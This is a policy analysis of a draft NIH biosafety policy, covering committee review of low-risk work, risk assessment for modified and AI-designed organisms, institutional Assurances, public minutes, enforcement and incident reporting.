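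The draft is also unclear about gene drive organisms. One part requires at least BSL-2 for them, while another lets NIH consider requests for lower containment. NIH probably means that only it can waive the BSL-2 minimum. But the requirement to publish decisions and the provision letting other IBCs rely on them cover only RG3 and RG4 agents.

### Four experiments from proposal to approval

Suppose a student wants to put a harmless gene for a fluorescent protein into *E. coli* K-12, a standard laboratory bacterium. Under the Guidelines, this is normally exempt and the student can start at once. Under the draft, the investigator in charge of the laboratory would assess the risk, propose BSL-1 and submit the project to the IBC. One IBC member could approve it and notify the others, and the approval would appear in the minutes of the next meeting. If the work continued for more than three years,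 the laboratory would have to apply again.

**An unmodified RG2 pathogen.** A microbiologist plans to study how natural *Staphylococcus aureus* grows on catheter plastic. The Guidelines do not apply, though her university may have its own rules. Under the draft, she would propose containment, probably BSL-2, and one IBC member could approve the project after checking her laboratory and her staff's training. The full committee would have to agree if she wanted to work at BSL-1 instead, and would normally review the project if she later decided to alter the bacterium's genes.

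**A weakened RG3 virus at BSL-2.** A laboratory wants to study a new, weakened strain of chikungunya virus at BSL-2. The natural virus is in RG3. One established vaccine strain is already in RG2, so a laboratory using it would not need to ask NIH for lower containment, but the new strain is not on the list. The IBC would examine the evidence that the strain is weaker, and its chair would petition NIH. If NIH agreed, the IBC could approve the work at BSL-2 or require additional precautions. NIH would then publish its decision, and a second university could get approval for the same work from its own full IBC.

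**A new animal virus.** Researchers find an unclassified bat virus and suspect that it can infect people. The Guidelines do not cover the natural virus. If NIH fixes the draft's definition of a biological agent so that the policy clearly applies, the IBC would send NIH its risk assessment and proposed containment, and the research could not begin until both the IBC and NIH had approved it. Research on the virus would need NIH's approval until the BMBL had an entry for it. A second laboratory might have to petition NIH as well, because the draft does not require NIH to publish its decisions on unclassified agents. In an outbreak, dozens of laboratories might submit the same question at once, so NIH should publish these decisions too and let other IBCs use them.

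### Would the draft cut red tape?

The current Guidelines exempt some experiments entirely (Section III-F) and let others start as soon as the investigator notifies the IBC (Section III-E), which reviews them afterward. The draft has neither option, so whether it would remove red tape for an experiment, as NIH claims, depends on how the Guidelines treat that experiment now.

| Low-risk work | Current Guidelines | Draft policy | Effect |
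|---|---|---|---|
| Most cloning in *E. coli* K-12 or baker's yeast | Exempt | One member approves first | More review |
| Most gene insertion in established cell lines | Exempt | One member approves first | More review |
| Research with purchased transgenic mice at BSL-1 | Purchase exempt | One member approves first | More review |
| Unmodified RG2 agents | Not covered | One member approves first | More review |
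| New lines of transgenic mice at BSL-1 | Notice at the start, full IBC later | One member approves first | Later start, smaller review |
| New lines of transgenic fruit flies or zebrafish at BSL-1 | Full IBC approves first | One member approves first | Less review |
| More than 10 liters of a harmless engineered bacterium | Full IBC approves first | One member approves first | Less review |
| Genetically modified plants | Notice or full IBC approval | Not covered | No review |

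NIH's claim is true for plant scientists, laboratories that modify flies or fish, and anyone who needs a minor change to an approved project. If an IBC meets once a month, having a single reviewer could save these laboratories weeks. But the claim is wrong for much of the most routine work in molecular biology, which now needs no review and would need some. Mouse research could require many forms, because the Guidelines exempt the breeding of most transgenic mice that can be housed at BSL-1, whereas the draft covers all "research conducted with transgenic organisms" at that level. An institution could avoid the forms only by deciding that a particular mouse poses no potential risk to human health.

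The extra burden would vary by university. Some universities already collect paperwork on experiments that the Guidelines exempt. For instance, James Madison University's *Exempt Experiments* (2025) sets out a procedure for submitting them. At such universities, the draft would mainly add a formal approval and an expiry date. The change would be bigger at universities that let scientists decide for themselves whether their work is exempt.

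One argument for ending the exemptions is that a scientist who misreads them may start work that needed review. The current list runs to several pages, with exceptions for large cultures, toxin genes and DNA from dangerous microbes. A quick check by someone who knows the rules would catch such mistakes, and the scientist would not have to wait for it. NIH could let investigators register simple BSL-1 work and begin at once, with an IBC member checking the form afterward, much as committees now handle new lines of transgenic mice. ABSA International (2026) also asked for tiers that lighten the review of low-risk work.

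In its February slides, NIH said it wanted oversight resources to be "calibrated to risk posed". The draft comes closer to that aim for RG3 and RG4 agents than for the lower risk groups, where a single reviewer could approve work with either a fluorescent *E. coli* or the unmodified anthrax bacterium. It would fit NIH's aim better to let the *E. coli* work start as soon as it is registered and to require full committee review for the anthrax work.

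## How would risk be judged, including for organisms designed with AI?

Under Section V of the draft policy, the investigator and the institutional biosafety committee (IBC) must each estimate, before an experiment starts, how likely an accidental exposure or release is and how much harm it could do to laboratory staff, the public or the environment. They consider the agent, any changes to its genes and what the laboratory plans to do with it. They then choose precautions that reduce the risk to "an acceptable level", which NIH does not define. For most of the detail, NIH refers them to the BMBL, the government's biosafety handbook.

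### From the agent to the choice of containment

The assessment starts with the agent's Risk Group. In the current Guidelines, NIH defines the groups by how serious the disease is and whether doctors can prevent or treat it. The draft has a longer list of criteria, including how fast the agent spreads, how small a dose can infect someone, how many people are already immune and how heavily an outbreak would burden hospitals. A virus that is rarely serious but spreads very quickly fits Risk Group 2 under the current definition, but could rank higher under the new criteria because it might fill hospital wards. But NIH plans to carry over its existing list of agents and has not said it will review the list against the new criteria.

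Assessors must not assume that an agent belongs to RG1 because it is not on the list. They have to judge it by its own properties and its relationship to listed agents. They consider different factors for materials other than microbes. For a toxin, they consider its potency, the amount and whether it is in a form that can enter cells. NIH compares the risks of many proteins to those of chemicals, because proteins cannot multiply, but treats prions separately because they can spread.

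The assessors next consider genetic changes. They start with the risks of the parent, the organism that the scientists modified, and ask whether the change makes it more or less dangerous. A change might help a virus spread or infect a new host, or it might leave the virus unable to replicate. The risk also depends on where a gene ends up, so adding a gene to a dangerous microbe is different from moving one of that microbe's genes into a harmless bacterium.

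The current Guidelines give committees general defaults for containment, which the draft lacks. Work with a modified RG2 agent usually takes place at BSL-2 and work with a modified RG3 agent at BSL-3, while modified RG4 agents require BSL-4. If an experiment is likely to make a viral vector more harmful or widen the range of hosts it can infect, the Guidelines advise committees to seriously consider raising containment by at least one level. An experienced committee may welcome the freedom of having no such defaults, but a small college that has never reviewed this kind of work would have less guidance.

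The third step is to consider what people will do with the material. Needles, animals, large cultures and procedures that create airborne droplets give an agent more ways to reach someone. Assessors have to compare these with how the agent infects people. A procedure that releases droplets is a greater concern with a respiratory virus than with one that spreads only through blood.

The laboratory then chooses its containment, which can be a standard Biosafety Level or one with added safeguards, such as respirators for staff who handle a respiratory virus at BSL-2. It can also use a weakened organism, or work in a place where an escaped organism could not survive. NIH's example is a tropical organism in an arctic climate. Clinics rarely match any Biosafety Level, so for clinical research the draft instead requires precautions such as gloves and protection for the eyes and lungs.

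### Should Risk Groups remain the baseline?

A Risk Group describes what an agent does to people who catch it, but not how likely they are to catch it during a particular task. The World Health Organization (WHO, 2021) gave the virus that causes COVID-19 as an example. People use rapid tests for it outside laboratories, while scientists who isolate the live virus need much stricter precautions. The Risk Group is the same in both cases, so it cannot determine on its own what containment is needed.

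NIH calls Risk Groups and Biosafety Levels "related but not equivalent", but people tend to assume the numbers match. In a draft of the fourth edition of its laboratory manual, WHO blamed earlier editions for the misconception that an agent's Risk Group corresponds directly to a Biosafety Level. A biosafety professional who responded to ABSA International's survey complained that people now treat the two as interchangeable.

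NIH asks whether the BMBL's Biosafety Levels should replace Risk Groups as the baseline. ABSA International wants to keep Risk Groups because people around the world understand them and use them as one element of an assessment. Other agencies use them too, including the US Geological Survey (USGS, 2026), which has four Risk Groups in its own biosafety rules but considers disease in healthy animals as well as in people. Dropping Risk Groups would also mean that NIH needs another way to sort experiments, because the draft uses them to determine who approves a project.

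Biosafety Levels would make an awkward replacement because the assessment is supposed to produce the level, and a laboratory that starts with one may see little reason to complete the assessment. The BMBL's recommendations also apply to known, natural agents and certain standard procedures, so they are least helpful for modified agents, which NIH singled out in its question.

Critics of Risk Groups also have good arguments. One respondent to ABSA International's survey objected to NIH's plan to use the groups to decide who may lower containment, because a well-documented weak strain of an RG3 agent poses a very different risk from the natural strain. Others wanted the groups to reflect harm to an agent's natural hosts and its potential to jump between species. Another wanted Risk Groups to be "one input and not the backbone" of an assessment. ABSA International's own position is similar,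 so the profession may be less divided than it looks.

WHO has gone further and discarded both Risk Groups and Biosafety Levels, according to *The 4th edition of the WHO Laboratory Biosafety Manual has been published* (2021), an announcement from the Autonomous University of Barcelona. Each laboratory instead assesses its own work and combines the precautions that suit it. WHO's example therefore gives little support to the alternative in NIH's question, which would drop one of the two scales and rely on the other.

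WHO's method avoids spending money on precautions a task does not need, but it depends on skilled assessors whose managers listen to them. Respondents to ABSA International's survey doubted that every institution has such people. One noted that risk assessments can vary widely depending on who does them. Another wanted NIH to create an online tool that would calculate a mandatory minimum level, so that scientists and managers could not negotiate over it. A third wrote that safety staff already struggle to get laboratories to respect BSL-1 practices unless they can point to the NIH Guidelines, and ten other participants endorsed the comment.

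On balance, NIH should keep Risk Groups as the starting point but make them more specific. It could put more of the well-studied weakened strains in lower groups, as it has done with the chikungunya vaccine strain. An online database of agents and their risks, like the Canadian one that another respondent recommended, would also help committees reach similar decisions about similar work.

### Organisms with several parents

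Risk Groups are harder to use when an organism contains genes from many sources and has no obvious parent. For these organisms, NIH would require at least three levels of analysis:

1. The Risk Group of each source, if it has one.
2. The functions of the sequences, such as whether they help a microbe spread or cause disease.
3. The probability that the sequences have effects in combination that they would not have separately.

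The current Guidelines recommend at least the first two and warn about combined effects, but do not make combined effects a separate level. The draft makes all three mandatory. Assessors would also have to consider the highest Risk Group among the sources, the share of the genome each source contributed, and the intended purpose of each sequence. They would start by assuming that every sequence works as it did in its original host.

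Suppose a harmless bacterium contains one gene from an RG3 bacterium. The highest Risk Group among the sources is RG3, but the work does not necessarily need BSL-3. If the gene is involved only in ordinary metabolism, it probably adds little danger. If it helps the RG3 bacterium cause disease, the assessors would have to start by assuming that it could do the same in its new host. They would then consider whether it might interact with the host's own genes. Under the current Guidelines, laboratories may generally do this kind of work at BSL-2, and the IBC may lower the containment level to BSL-1.

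The starting assumption is usually cautious because many genes work poorly or not at all in a foreign host. A laboratory would still need evidence to dismiss a dangerous gene on that ground. The assumption is less useful if a gene does something new in its new setting, which is why there is a third level.

That level will be the hardest to apply. A committee can look up a Risk Group and read about what a gene does, but it may have no comparable organism from which to estimate a combined effect. NIH doesn't say how to make that estimate or how to turn the three answers into a Biosafety Level. The share of the genome can also be misleading, because a short stretch of DNA may account for much of a microbe's danger. NIH suggests that possible combined effects may justify higher containment until scientists know more. It should make higher containment the default when a committee can't estimate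 the combined effects.

### Fixed minimums for gene drives and influenza

NIH would set minimum biosafety levels for two kinds of research. The minimum for gene drive organisms would remain BSL-2, but the draft refers only to the general laboratory level, while the current Guidelines specify separate versions for animals and plants. The animal version includes ways to prevent animals from exchanging genes, which matters because a gene drive spreads when organisms breed. The final policy should specify which version applies to, for example, a laboratory with gene drive mosquitoes.

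The rule for influenza depends on counting. The virus's genome comes in eight separate segments, and a virus in a laboratory may have segments from more than one parent. Under the draft, the minimum Biosafety Level matches the Risk Group of the virus that supplied the majority of the segments. For a virus with one RG2 parent and one RG3 parent, the count gives these results:

| Segments from the RG3 virus | Segments from the RG2 virus | Minimum level by count |
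|---|---|---|
| 5 to 8 | 0 to 3 | BSL-3 |
| 4 | 4 | Not settled |
| 0 to 3 | 5 to 8 | BSL-2 |

If two parents supply four segments each, neither has a majority, so the rule gives no result. The same problem can arise with three parents. If two RG3 viruses supply three segments each and an RG2 virus supplies the other two, no single virus supplies a majority, even though six of the eight segments come from RG3 viruses. The Guidelines have the same gap. NIH could close it by counting segments by Risk Group instead of by virus, and by applying the higher level when there is a tie.

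The count is easy to check, but it gives all eight segments equal weight even though they do different things. It also ties the Biosafety Level directly to the Risk Group, which NIH advises against elsewhere in the draft. The rule is defensible as a minimum if committees still assess what the segments do.

Regardless of the count, a laboratory must use an enhanced form of BSL-3 and have an occupational health plan if it works with a virus that contains even one gene from the 1918 pandemic virus, the H2N2 viruses that infected people between 1957 and 1968, or a particular lineage of highly pathogenic H5N1 bird flu.

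The current Guidelines have similar requirements but allow exceptions that are missing from the draft. For example, an IBC may permit BSL-2 for a virus with a minority of its genes from H5N1 if the IBC's risk assessment supports the lower level and the virus is excluded from the select agent rules. Certain weakened H2N2 vaccine strains may also stay at BSL-2. NIH may restore the exceptions in its supplementary materials, but under the draft this work "must" take place at enhanced BSL-3, and guidance cannot safely contradict that. Without exceptions in the policy itself, some vaccine laboratories might have to move to a much more expensive facility or petition NIH to stay where they are.

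### Organisms designed with AI

The draft mentions artificial intelligence only once, in its definition of a "novel agent or organism". NIH's examples of these deliberately designed organisms include ones "generated by synthetic biology in conjunction with artificial intelligence". AI is only an example, so the same organism would still count as novel if a person had designed it without AI. This fits the draft's focus on risk rather than technique.

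Under the draft, NIH would set the containment level for novel agents that the BMBL does not cover, including designs unlike any familiar organism. Committees will need NIH to do this more often the further AI designs depart from natural organisms.

In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) used AI to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They used a well-studied natural phage as the template and genome language models, which learn patterns from DNA much as a chatbot learns from text. They explained that designing a whole genome is difficult because a single mutation can make even a very simple one fail. Science News' *AI generated its first working genome* noted that phages do not infect people.

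The team tested 285 designs, and 16 produced working phages, according to *How We Built the First AI-Generated Genomes* by Arc Institute, the research institute behind the project. Each of the 16 had between 67 and 392 new mutations compared with its nearest natural relative. The one with 392 was 93% identical to its relative but would count as a new species by some standards.

The parent-based approach would still have worked reasonably well here, because the template was known, every working phage had a close natural relative, and the phages infected the kind of bacteria the team had chosen. But King and colleagues found that the phages varied in fitness, and that one used a DNA-packaging protein only distantly related to the template's. A committee that looked only at the template would have missed those differences.

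Individual genes can depart further from nature. In *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model*, Merchant, King and colleagues (2025) gave the AI model Evo the DNA that surrounds genes with a certain function, and Evo generated new sequences likely to have related functions. Some of these sequences fall outside the range of known natural ones. Such a gene has no source organism, so there is no Risk Group to use in the first level of NIH's analysis. The starting assumption also fails, because the gene has no original host.

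The assessment then has to rely mostly on the second level, the function of the sequence. The designers know what they wanted the gene to do, but it may do something else as well. Scientists often predict a gene's function by comparing it with genes they already understand, which works less well for more unusual genes. *From prompts to genomes* (Wicaksono and Parikesit, 2026), a proposal for checking AI-designed genomes, makes this point and argues that greater novelty increases the need for laboratory tests of function and for safety assessment.

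NIH's approach should therefore work for AI-designed variants of familiar microbes, but it needs an addition for sequences without a natural source. The evidence that an IBC must send with a petition to NIH suits a weakened natural virus better than a new design, which may have no stronger original for comparison. For new designs, NIH could ask for test results showing what the sequence does. Laboratories would also need a cautious interim containment level for those tests.

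A biosafety professional in ABSA International's survey urged NIH to plan for AI-driven biology in which people have limited oversight of how a design works. But NIH should avoid reviewing every AI design itself. The phages might fall outside the policy because they pose little risk to human health. But if an institution decided that the policy covered them, they could need NIH approval because the definition of "novel" is broad. NIH could limit the definition to designs that might infect people or whose effects nobody can predict.

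### Designs that exist only on a computer

The draft covers laboratory research, so a scientist could design a genome on a computer without an IBC's approval. The policy would apply only when someone planned to make the organism, and only if that work fell within its scope.

The policy on dangerous gain-of-function research, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 2026), draws a similar line. It does not prohibit purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless the work involves an "entity of concern". That term covers research in countries the government lists as a concern, and research abroad by institutions or people on its lists. The policy does apply to a proposal to make or modify an agent from a computer design if the work would count as dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research.

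This line makes sense for biosafety, because a computer file cannot infect anyone by accident. It works less well for biosecurity, because someone could steal or copy a dangerous design before any laboratory had made the organism. The July policy also directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to convene an interagency group to monitor developments in AI and biology, but it does not set a deadline for the group's work or give the group the power to stop a project.

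Another possible checkpoint is the purchase of synthetic DNA, which many laboratories order from specialist companies. In June 2026, technology executives and scientists, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, called on lawmakers to require screening and record-keeping for online DNA orders, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*. The draft has no rules on DNA orders and would rely on investigators to bring an AI-designed organism to the IBC before they made it.

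## What would institutions have to set up, and what if they fail?

An institution could not do research covered by the draft policy until NIH had approved its Biosafety Assurance, a written promise to comply. It would also need an IBC that meets NIH's membership rules, someone to inspect its laboratories, and a website where the public can read the committee's minutes. Many institutions already have most of these, so the setup work would fall mainly on those that have never needed an IBC.

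### The Biosafety Assurance

The Assurance would come from the institution's Authorized Organizational Representative, the official who can commit it to the terms of a grant. NIH would require contact details for the people in charge of biosafety, including the IBC's chair and any Biological Safety Officer (BSO). The institution would also have to disclose whether it has BSL-3 or BSL-4 laboratories, works with gene drive organisms or uses an outside company to run its IBC. Much of the rest of the Assurance would be web links to the institution's safety procedures, committee roster, minutes, incident reports and summaries of staff training.

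Institutions currently register their IBCs with NIH and report any changes every year. Under the draft, they would instead keep an up-to-date roster on their own websites and file an Assurance that lasts up to four years. They would file less often, but the Assurance would be a promise about their whole biosafety program, and NIH could reject it, restrict it or later withdraw its approval.

The six months between the final policy and its effective date may not be long enough for NIH to approve every Assurance. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) put the number of registered IBCs in "the thousands". If only 2,000 institutions applied, NIH would have to approve about 16 Assurances on each of the roughly 125 working days in those six months.

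The number of Assurances could differ from the number of IBCs because some institutions have more than one committee and others would come under NIH's biosafety rules for the first time. Small clinics that host trials add to the uncertainty. Eisenman, Debold and Riddle (2021) reported in *A Changing World in Gene Therapy Research* that the share of registered IBCs run by outside companies rose from 35% to 60% between 2019 and 2021, as gene therapy trials spread to clinics without their own committees. (All three worked for Advarra, which sells this service.) Some of these clinics may no longer need an IBC, because the draft would probably end committee review of many messenger RNA trials.

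NIH could probably check that thousands of Assurances are complete, but not read every institution's procedures closely. The draft sets no deadline for NIH's decisions, although Advarra's staff had asked for faster registration of trial sites. Read literally, the draft would require a university to stop its existing research on the effective date if NIH had not yet reached its application. NIH should treat any Assurance submitted on time as valid until it decides. It could also give the first Assurances terms of different lengths so they don't all expire together.

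### Who sits on the committee

An IBC would need at least five members with the expertise to assess the institution's research, including at least two community representatives from outside the institution. The current rules set the same minimums, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*.

Some research would require particular voting members:

- a BSO, if the institution works at BSL-3 or BSL-4 or with gene drive organisms;
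- an expert in animal containment, if it works with farm animals or others that cannot live in isolators;
- an expert in ecological or environmental risk, if the committee reviews gene drive research, though a consultant can fill this role.

The current Guidelines also call for a plant expert when a committee reviews certain plant experiments. The draft would drop this role because it does not cover modified plants.

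The outside members are supposed to represent the public, but a committee could approve research without them. In its draft template for minutes, NIH (2026) recommends but does not require that at least one of them be present for a quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid meeting. Members who step aside because of a conflict of interest still count toward the quorum. Suppose a five-member committee sets its quorum at three, and three university employees attend. If one steps aside because the project is hers, the other two can approve it under the rules without anyone from the community taking part. NIH should require at least one outside member to be present for a quorum.

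Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022) reports that many outside members are scientists or biosafety experts. David Gillum, a former president of ABSA International, said that companies had asked him to serve as a community member. Such expertise can be useful. At a Columbia University meeting that Undark attended, a community member with clinical research experience questioned whether a laboratory could keep two dangerous coronaviruses from mixing. But a committee made up entirely of specialists may not know what worries people who live nearby.

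The draft bars IBC members from reviewing their own projects or those in which they have "any other conflict of interest", but it does not define that phrase. This could matter for junior scientists who review senior colleagues' work. Zach Adelman, an insect geneticist, became chair of Virginia Tech's IBC while seeking tenure, which depends on the approval of senior colleagues. He told Undark that he sometimes had to tell senior researchers their work fell short, and that these conversations could become confrontational. NIH could say whether a member should step aside when the applicant has power over the member's career.

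### Who does what

The draft divides the main duties as follows:

| Who | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Institution | Submits the Assurance; sets up the IBC; ensures that committee members, investigators and laboratory staff have training; keeps records; runs an occupational health program if the research or other rules require one |
| IBC | Approves research and sets containment; checks on approved work; adopts emergency plans; reviews incidents; posts minutes and incident reports |
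| BSO | Inspects laboratories; investigates incidents; reports violations and significant problems to the IBC and the institution; gives technical advice |
| Principal investigator | Makes the first risk assessment; gets approval before starting; trains and supervises staff; maintains equipment; reports incidents |

Institutions would need a BSO only for work at BSL-3 or BSL-4 or with gene drive organisms. The current Guidelines also require one for large-scale work with engineered organisms. Other institutions would have to give the BSO's duties to another official, but the draft sets no qualifications for that person. A university with fifty BSL-2 laboratories could therefore choose an administrator who has never worked in biosafety.

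The BSO also lacks independence. The institution employs the officer and receives the officer's reports, and the draft does not protect a BSO who reports a senior scientist. The BSO votes on projects and later inspects them. This helps the committee learn what happens in the laboratories, but the officer may have to find fault with a plan he or she approved.

### Public minutes

Until June 2025, institutions had to provide minutes only on request, and some were slow to do so or refused. In 2004, the activist Edward Hammond asked 390 IBCs for their minutes. Many universities declined, and some did not seem to have an active committee, according to Undark. Undark later asked eight New York City-area institutions for minutes, and none had supplied them after six weeks. Four eventually did, and a fifth said after nearly five months that its minutes were ready to mail.

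NIH now expects institutions to post the approved minutes of every institutional biosafety committee (IBC) meeting held on or after June 1, 2025. NIH publishes the committees' rosters itself. In December 2025, it began requiring each IBC's registration to include the web address of its minutes, according to *Public Posting of IBC Meeting Minutes on an Institutional Website* (Doyle, 2026), a memo to clients of WCG, which provides IBC services. WCG had been posting its clients' minutes on its own site, but NIH told the company that each institution must post them on the institution's site.

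The draft would keep the posting rule and make NIH's template compulsory. The minutes would record who attended, the risks of each project, the containment level, the vote and any approvals by delegated review, but would not have to attribute remarks to individuals. The April 2026 minutes that NIH (2026) posted for its own committee list the ten members present and identify two of them as unaffiliated.

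An IBC would have to approve its minutes by its next meeting, then post them immediately and keep them online for at least five years. But the draft does not set a minimum number of meetings, so a committee that meets twice a year could take six months to post its minutes.

Institutions could redact:

- trade secrets and other confidential commercial information;
- members' home addresses and telephone numbers;
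- specific information that would directly compromise institutional or national security.

Institutions could not redact the names of members or principal investigators, grant numbers, or the biological agents in use, including select agents. NIH's *FAQs About IBC Meetings and Minutes* contain nearly the same list and explain that this information is generally already available on university websites, in publications and in grant databases. That argument is good for publicly funded research but weaker for a company's unpublished project at a university. NIH should clarify whether the company could keep the biological agent it uses confidential.

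Publishing names is also sensitive because some scientists have received threats. Rebecca Moritz, the biosafety director at Colorado State University, told Undark that she supported transparency as long as it did not endanger intellectual property, security or a researcher's personal safety. But without names, readers could not check whether a committee had outside members or whether someone had voted on their own project.

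Anyone can now check whether a committee meets at all, whereas Hammond had to send a letter and wait a long time to find out. But the committee writes its own minutes, and the draft only encourages institutions to open the meetings to the public.

### Enforcement

The policy would not be a statute, so an institution that broke it would risk its grants but not a fine or prosecution under the policy. NIH could add special conditions to an award, terminate it, or consider the violation when deciding on future awards. The July 2026 policy, which also requires a separate review structure, carries heavier penalties, including up to five years of ineligibility for funding, according to Mondaq.

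NIH could also withdraw its approval of the Assurance. Taken literally, the draft would then require the institution to stop all its research with biohazards, including work that others pay for. This could be much harsher than ending one grant, but the draft does not say what would justify withdrawing approval or how an institution could appeal. The federal procedures the draft cites apply when NIH proposes to suspend, limit or terminate funding. NIH should add similar safeguards for Assurances.

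Congress has considered stronger rules before. In the 1970s, Senator Edward Kennedy proposed an independent commission to regulate genetic engineering, but major scientific organizations opposed the bill and it failed. *Innovation in biosafety oversight* says such bills failed partly because the NIH Guidelines were successful.

Boston and Cambridge, Massachusetts, have their own laws requiring anyone who works with recombinant DNA to have an IBC, whether or not they receive NIH money. Boston also requires research at BSL-3 or BSL-4 to get approval from an independent committee convened by its public health commission. A Boston University official told Undark that the local rules can cause delays and do not necessarily make anyone safer. The commission replied that its involvement, including laboratory inspections, provides assurance that federal oversight alone cannot.

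NIH does not routinely look for violations. Jessica Tucker, then acting deputy director of its Office of Science Policy, told Undark for a 2022 article that NIH did not audit institutional biosafety committees because "that isn't really our role as a funder". The draft would not add audits or federal inspections, so NIH would have to rely on institutions to report their own violations and on complaints from staff or the public.

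NIH sometimes acts when it learns of a problem. After Adelman joined Virginia Tech's IBC in 2007, NIH concluded that the committee was not working properly and made it review all the relevant research on campus again. But Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a longtime critic of US biosafety policy, argues that the system has a built-in conflict of interest because institutions oversee their own research. He wants binding rules and an independent federal agency to enforce them. Barbara Johnson, a biosafety consultant, says institutions do have reason to be strict, because a weak program can get them into trouble in many ways. In her experience, weak programs are rare.

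Only Congress could create the agency that Ebright wants, but NIH could do more by itself. For instance, it could check the minutes of a random sample of IBCs each year and visit those that seem inactive.

### How well do the committees work, and what do they cost?

The survey evidence is old and discouraging. Researchers surveyed hundreds of IBCs in 2002, 2007 and 2010, according to Undark. Many of those that replied did not train their members, and many broke NIH's rules by approving some research without the full committee. In 2010, nearly 30 institutions said they had no formal process to ensure that relevant experiments reached the IBC. The true picture may have been worse, since inactive committees were probably less likely to reply. The draft would allow delegated review of lower-risk work, so some of the approvals made without the full committee would no longer break the rules.

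More recent evidence is mostly anecdotal. Undark's reporter watched three IBC meetings in the New York area and described brisk discussions of a wide range of research. The institutions that let the reporter in may have had better committees than those that never replied. Adelman said that before NIH intervened, researchers at Virginia Tech were used to "rubber-stamping", but his experience as chair convinced him that an IBC can be effective with a committed leader and strong university support.

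None of this shows whether better committees prevent accidents. Public minutes should make this easier to study, because researchers can now compare how often committees ask for changes, require stricter containment or defer a project.

The cost of an IBC depends on how much research it reviews. The founder of Clinical Biosafety Services, a company that operated more than 500 IBCs, told Undark that clients paid around $6,000 a year and committee members received about $150 per meeting. A research university would need to spend much more, mainly on staff time. Adelman's committee reviewed applications of 50 to 100 pages each, and sometimes had to find an expert at another institution.

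Commercial committees can help small clinics, which often have no biosafety experts. They can also be fast; Advarra aimed to review proposals within six business days. But a company that often rejected proposals might lose clients. Daniel Eisenman of Advarra denied that this affects its decisions, saying that pay does not depend on them and that rubber-stamping would damage the company's reputation. Under the draft, institutions that use such companies would have to say so in their Assurances.

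NIH acknowledges that institutions will need resources, but the draft offers guidance documents and no money. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) found that unfunded administrative work was already a concern in 2024. The 45 biosafety professionals, researchers and others at its workshop discussed a different federal policy, on high-risk pathogen research, which the government later withdrew. They supported that policy's goals but saw the extra work as a major obstacle.

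Biosafety Now told NIH that IBCs should have resources similar to those of other oversight committees. The draft sets no minimum budget or staffing, even though it would give IBCs many more projects to review. NIH could ask institutions to report their IBC's budget and staffing in the Assurance, to see whether the committee has enough staff for its workload before something goes wrong.

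## Which accidents would have to be reported?

The draft policy would require an institution to notify NIH of certain incidents within 24 hours and to send a full report within 30 days. The IBC would deal with less serious incidents itself, and some small spills would need no report. Institutions would also have to post all their incident reports online, including those that do not go to NIH. Today, anyone who wants to read an unpublished report has to request it under the Freedom of Information Act.

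### What goes to NIH and what stays local

The draft lists five kinds of incident that institutions must report to NIH:

- a confirmed or potential laboratory-acquired infection, meaning one that someone catches through laboratory work;
- a release or loss of containment that could put the community at risk;
- any incident at BSL-3 or BSL-4, including equipment failures and missing samples that may affect public health;
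- an exposure at BSL-2 that requires "agent-specific treatment beyond basic first aid", such as an antibiotic against the microbe involved;
- any violation of the policy, at any Biosafety Level, such as working without IBC approval.

The IBC would handle milder exposures at BSL-1 and BSL-2, and most incidents with animals at those levels, such as bites and escapes. Minor spills of low-risk agents would generally need no report if staff contained them and cleaned them up properly. The draft also makes an exception for people treated only as a precaution against a microbe that was not part of the experiment. For example, a scientist bitten by a monkey might take medicine against herpes B virus, which monkeys can carry. The institution would have to tell NIH only if the scientist became infected.

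Institutions currently have 30 days to report significant accidents, illnesses, problems and violations, according to NIH's *FAQs on Incident Reporting* (2022). They must immediately report an "overt" exposure at BSL-2, such as a prick from a contaminated needle, and even a potential exposure at BSL-3 or BSL-4. The Guidelines do not require reports of accidents with unmodified pathogens.

| Incident | NIH Guidelines | Draft policy |
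|---|---|---|
| Exposure at BSL-2 that needs agent-specific treatment | NIH immediately, if overt | NIH within 24 hours |
| Exposure at BSL-2 that needs only first aid | NIH immediately, if overt | IBC only |
| Potential exposure at BSL-3 or BSL-4 | NIH immediately | NIH within 24 hours |
| Equipment failure at BSL-3 or BSL-4 with no potential exposure | NIH within 30 days, if significant | NIH within 24 hours |
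| Work without IBC approval | NIH within 30 days | NIH within 24 hours |
| Minor, contained spill of a low-risk agent | Generally no report | Generally no report |

The draft would change the test for reporting a BSL-2 accident to NIH from whether someone had an overt exposure to whether the person needs treatment. NIH would receive fewer reports of needlesticks that caused no harm, but the need for treatment is a poor measure of danger. Doctors have no standard antiviral drug for dengue, so a needlestick with dengue virus might not meet the test, while one with an easily treated bacterium would. The institution might still have to report the dengue needlestick as a "potential" infection, but the draft does not say whether that term requires symptoms. If exposure alone counts, institutions would have to report almost every BSL-2 needlestick, and the treatment test would serve no purpose.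 NIH should define the term and also require reports of exposures to serious agents that have no treatment.

The test also works badly when people do not see a doctor. The Intercept's *Bent Over in Pain* (2022), an investigation based on more than 5,500 pages of NIH records, described a spill of seasonal flu virus at Tufts University in early 2020. The spill may have exposed five people, none of whom was wearing a mask at first. NIH criticized the laboratory for lacking protective equipment and safety signs, and the researchers for not seeking appropriate medical care. Under the draft, a university might report a similar spill only to its own IBC, and NIH would not review it.

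The draft is much stricter at BSL-3 and BSL-4, where institutions would have to report "any incident". *Incident reporting and biosafety training in a BSL-3 select agent facility* analyzed three years of reports from one facility and found that most involved very minor events inside a biosafety cabinet, a ventilated enclosure that protects the user. Read literally, the draft would require the facility to notify NIH of each one within 24 hours. In *Supplementary material for “Human error in high-biocontainment labs”*, Klotz (2019) noted that the select agent rules did not require a BSL-3 laboratory to report a spill inside a cabinet, while under its current rules NIH wanted reports of all spills. Klotz thought the select agent rules were more reasonable. NIH could adopt a similar exception and ask for a yearly list of these events instead.

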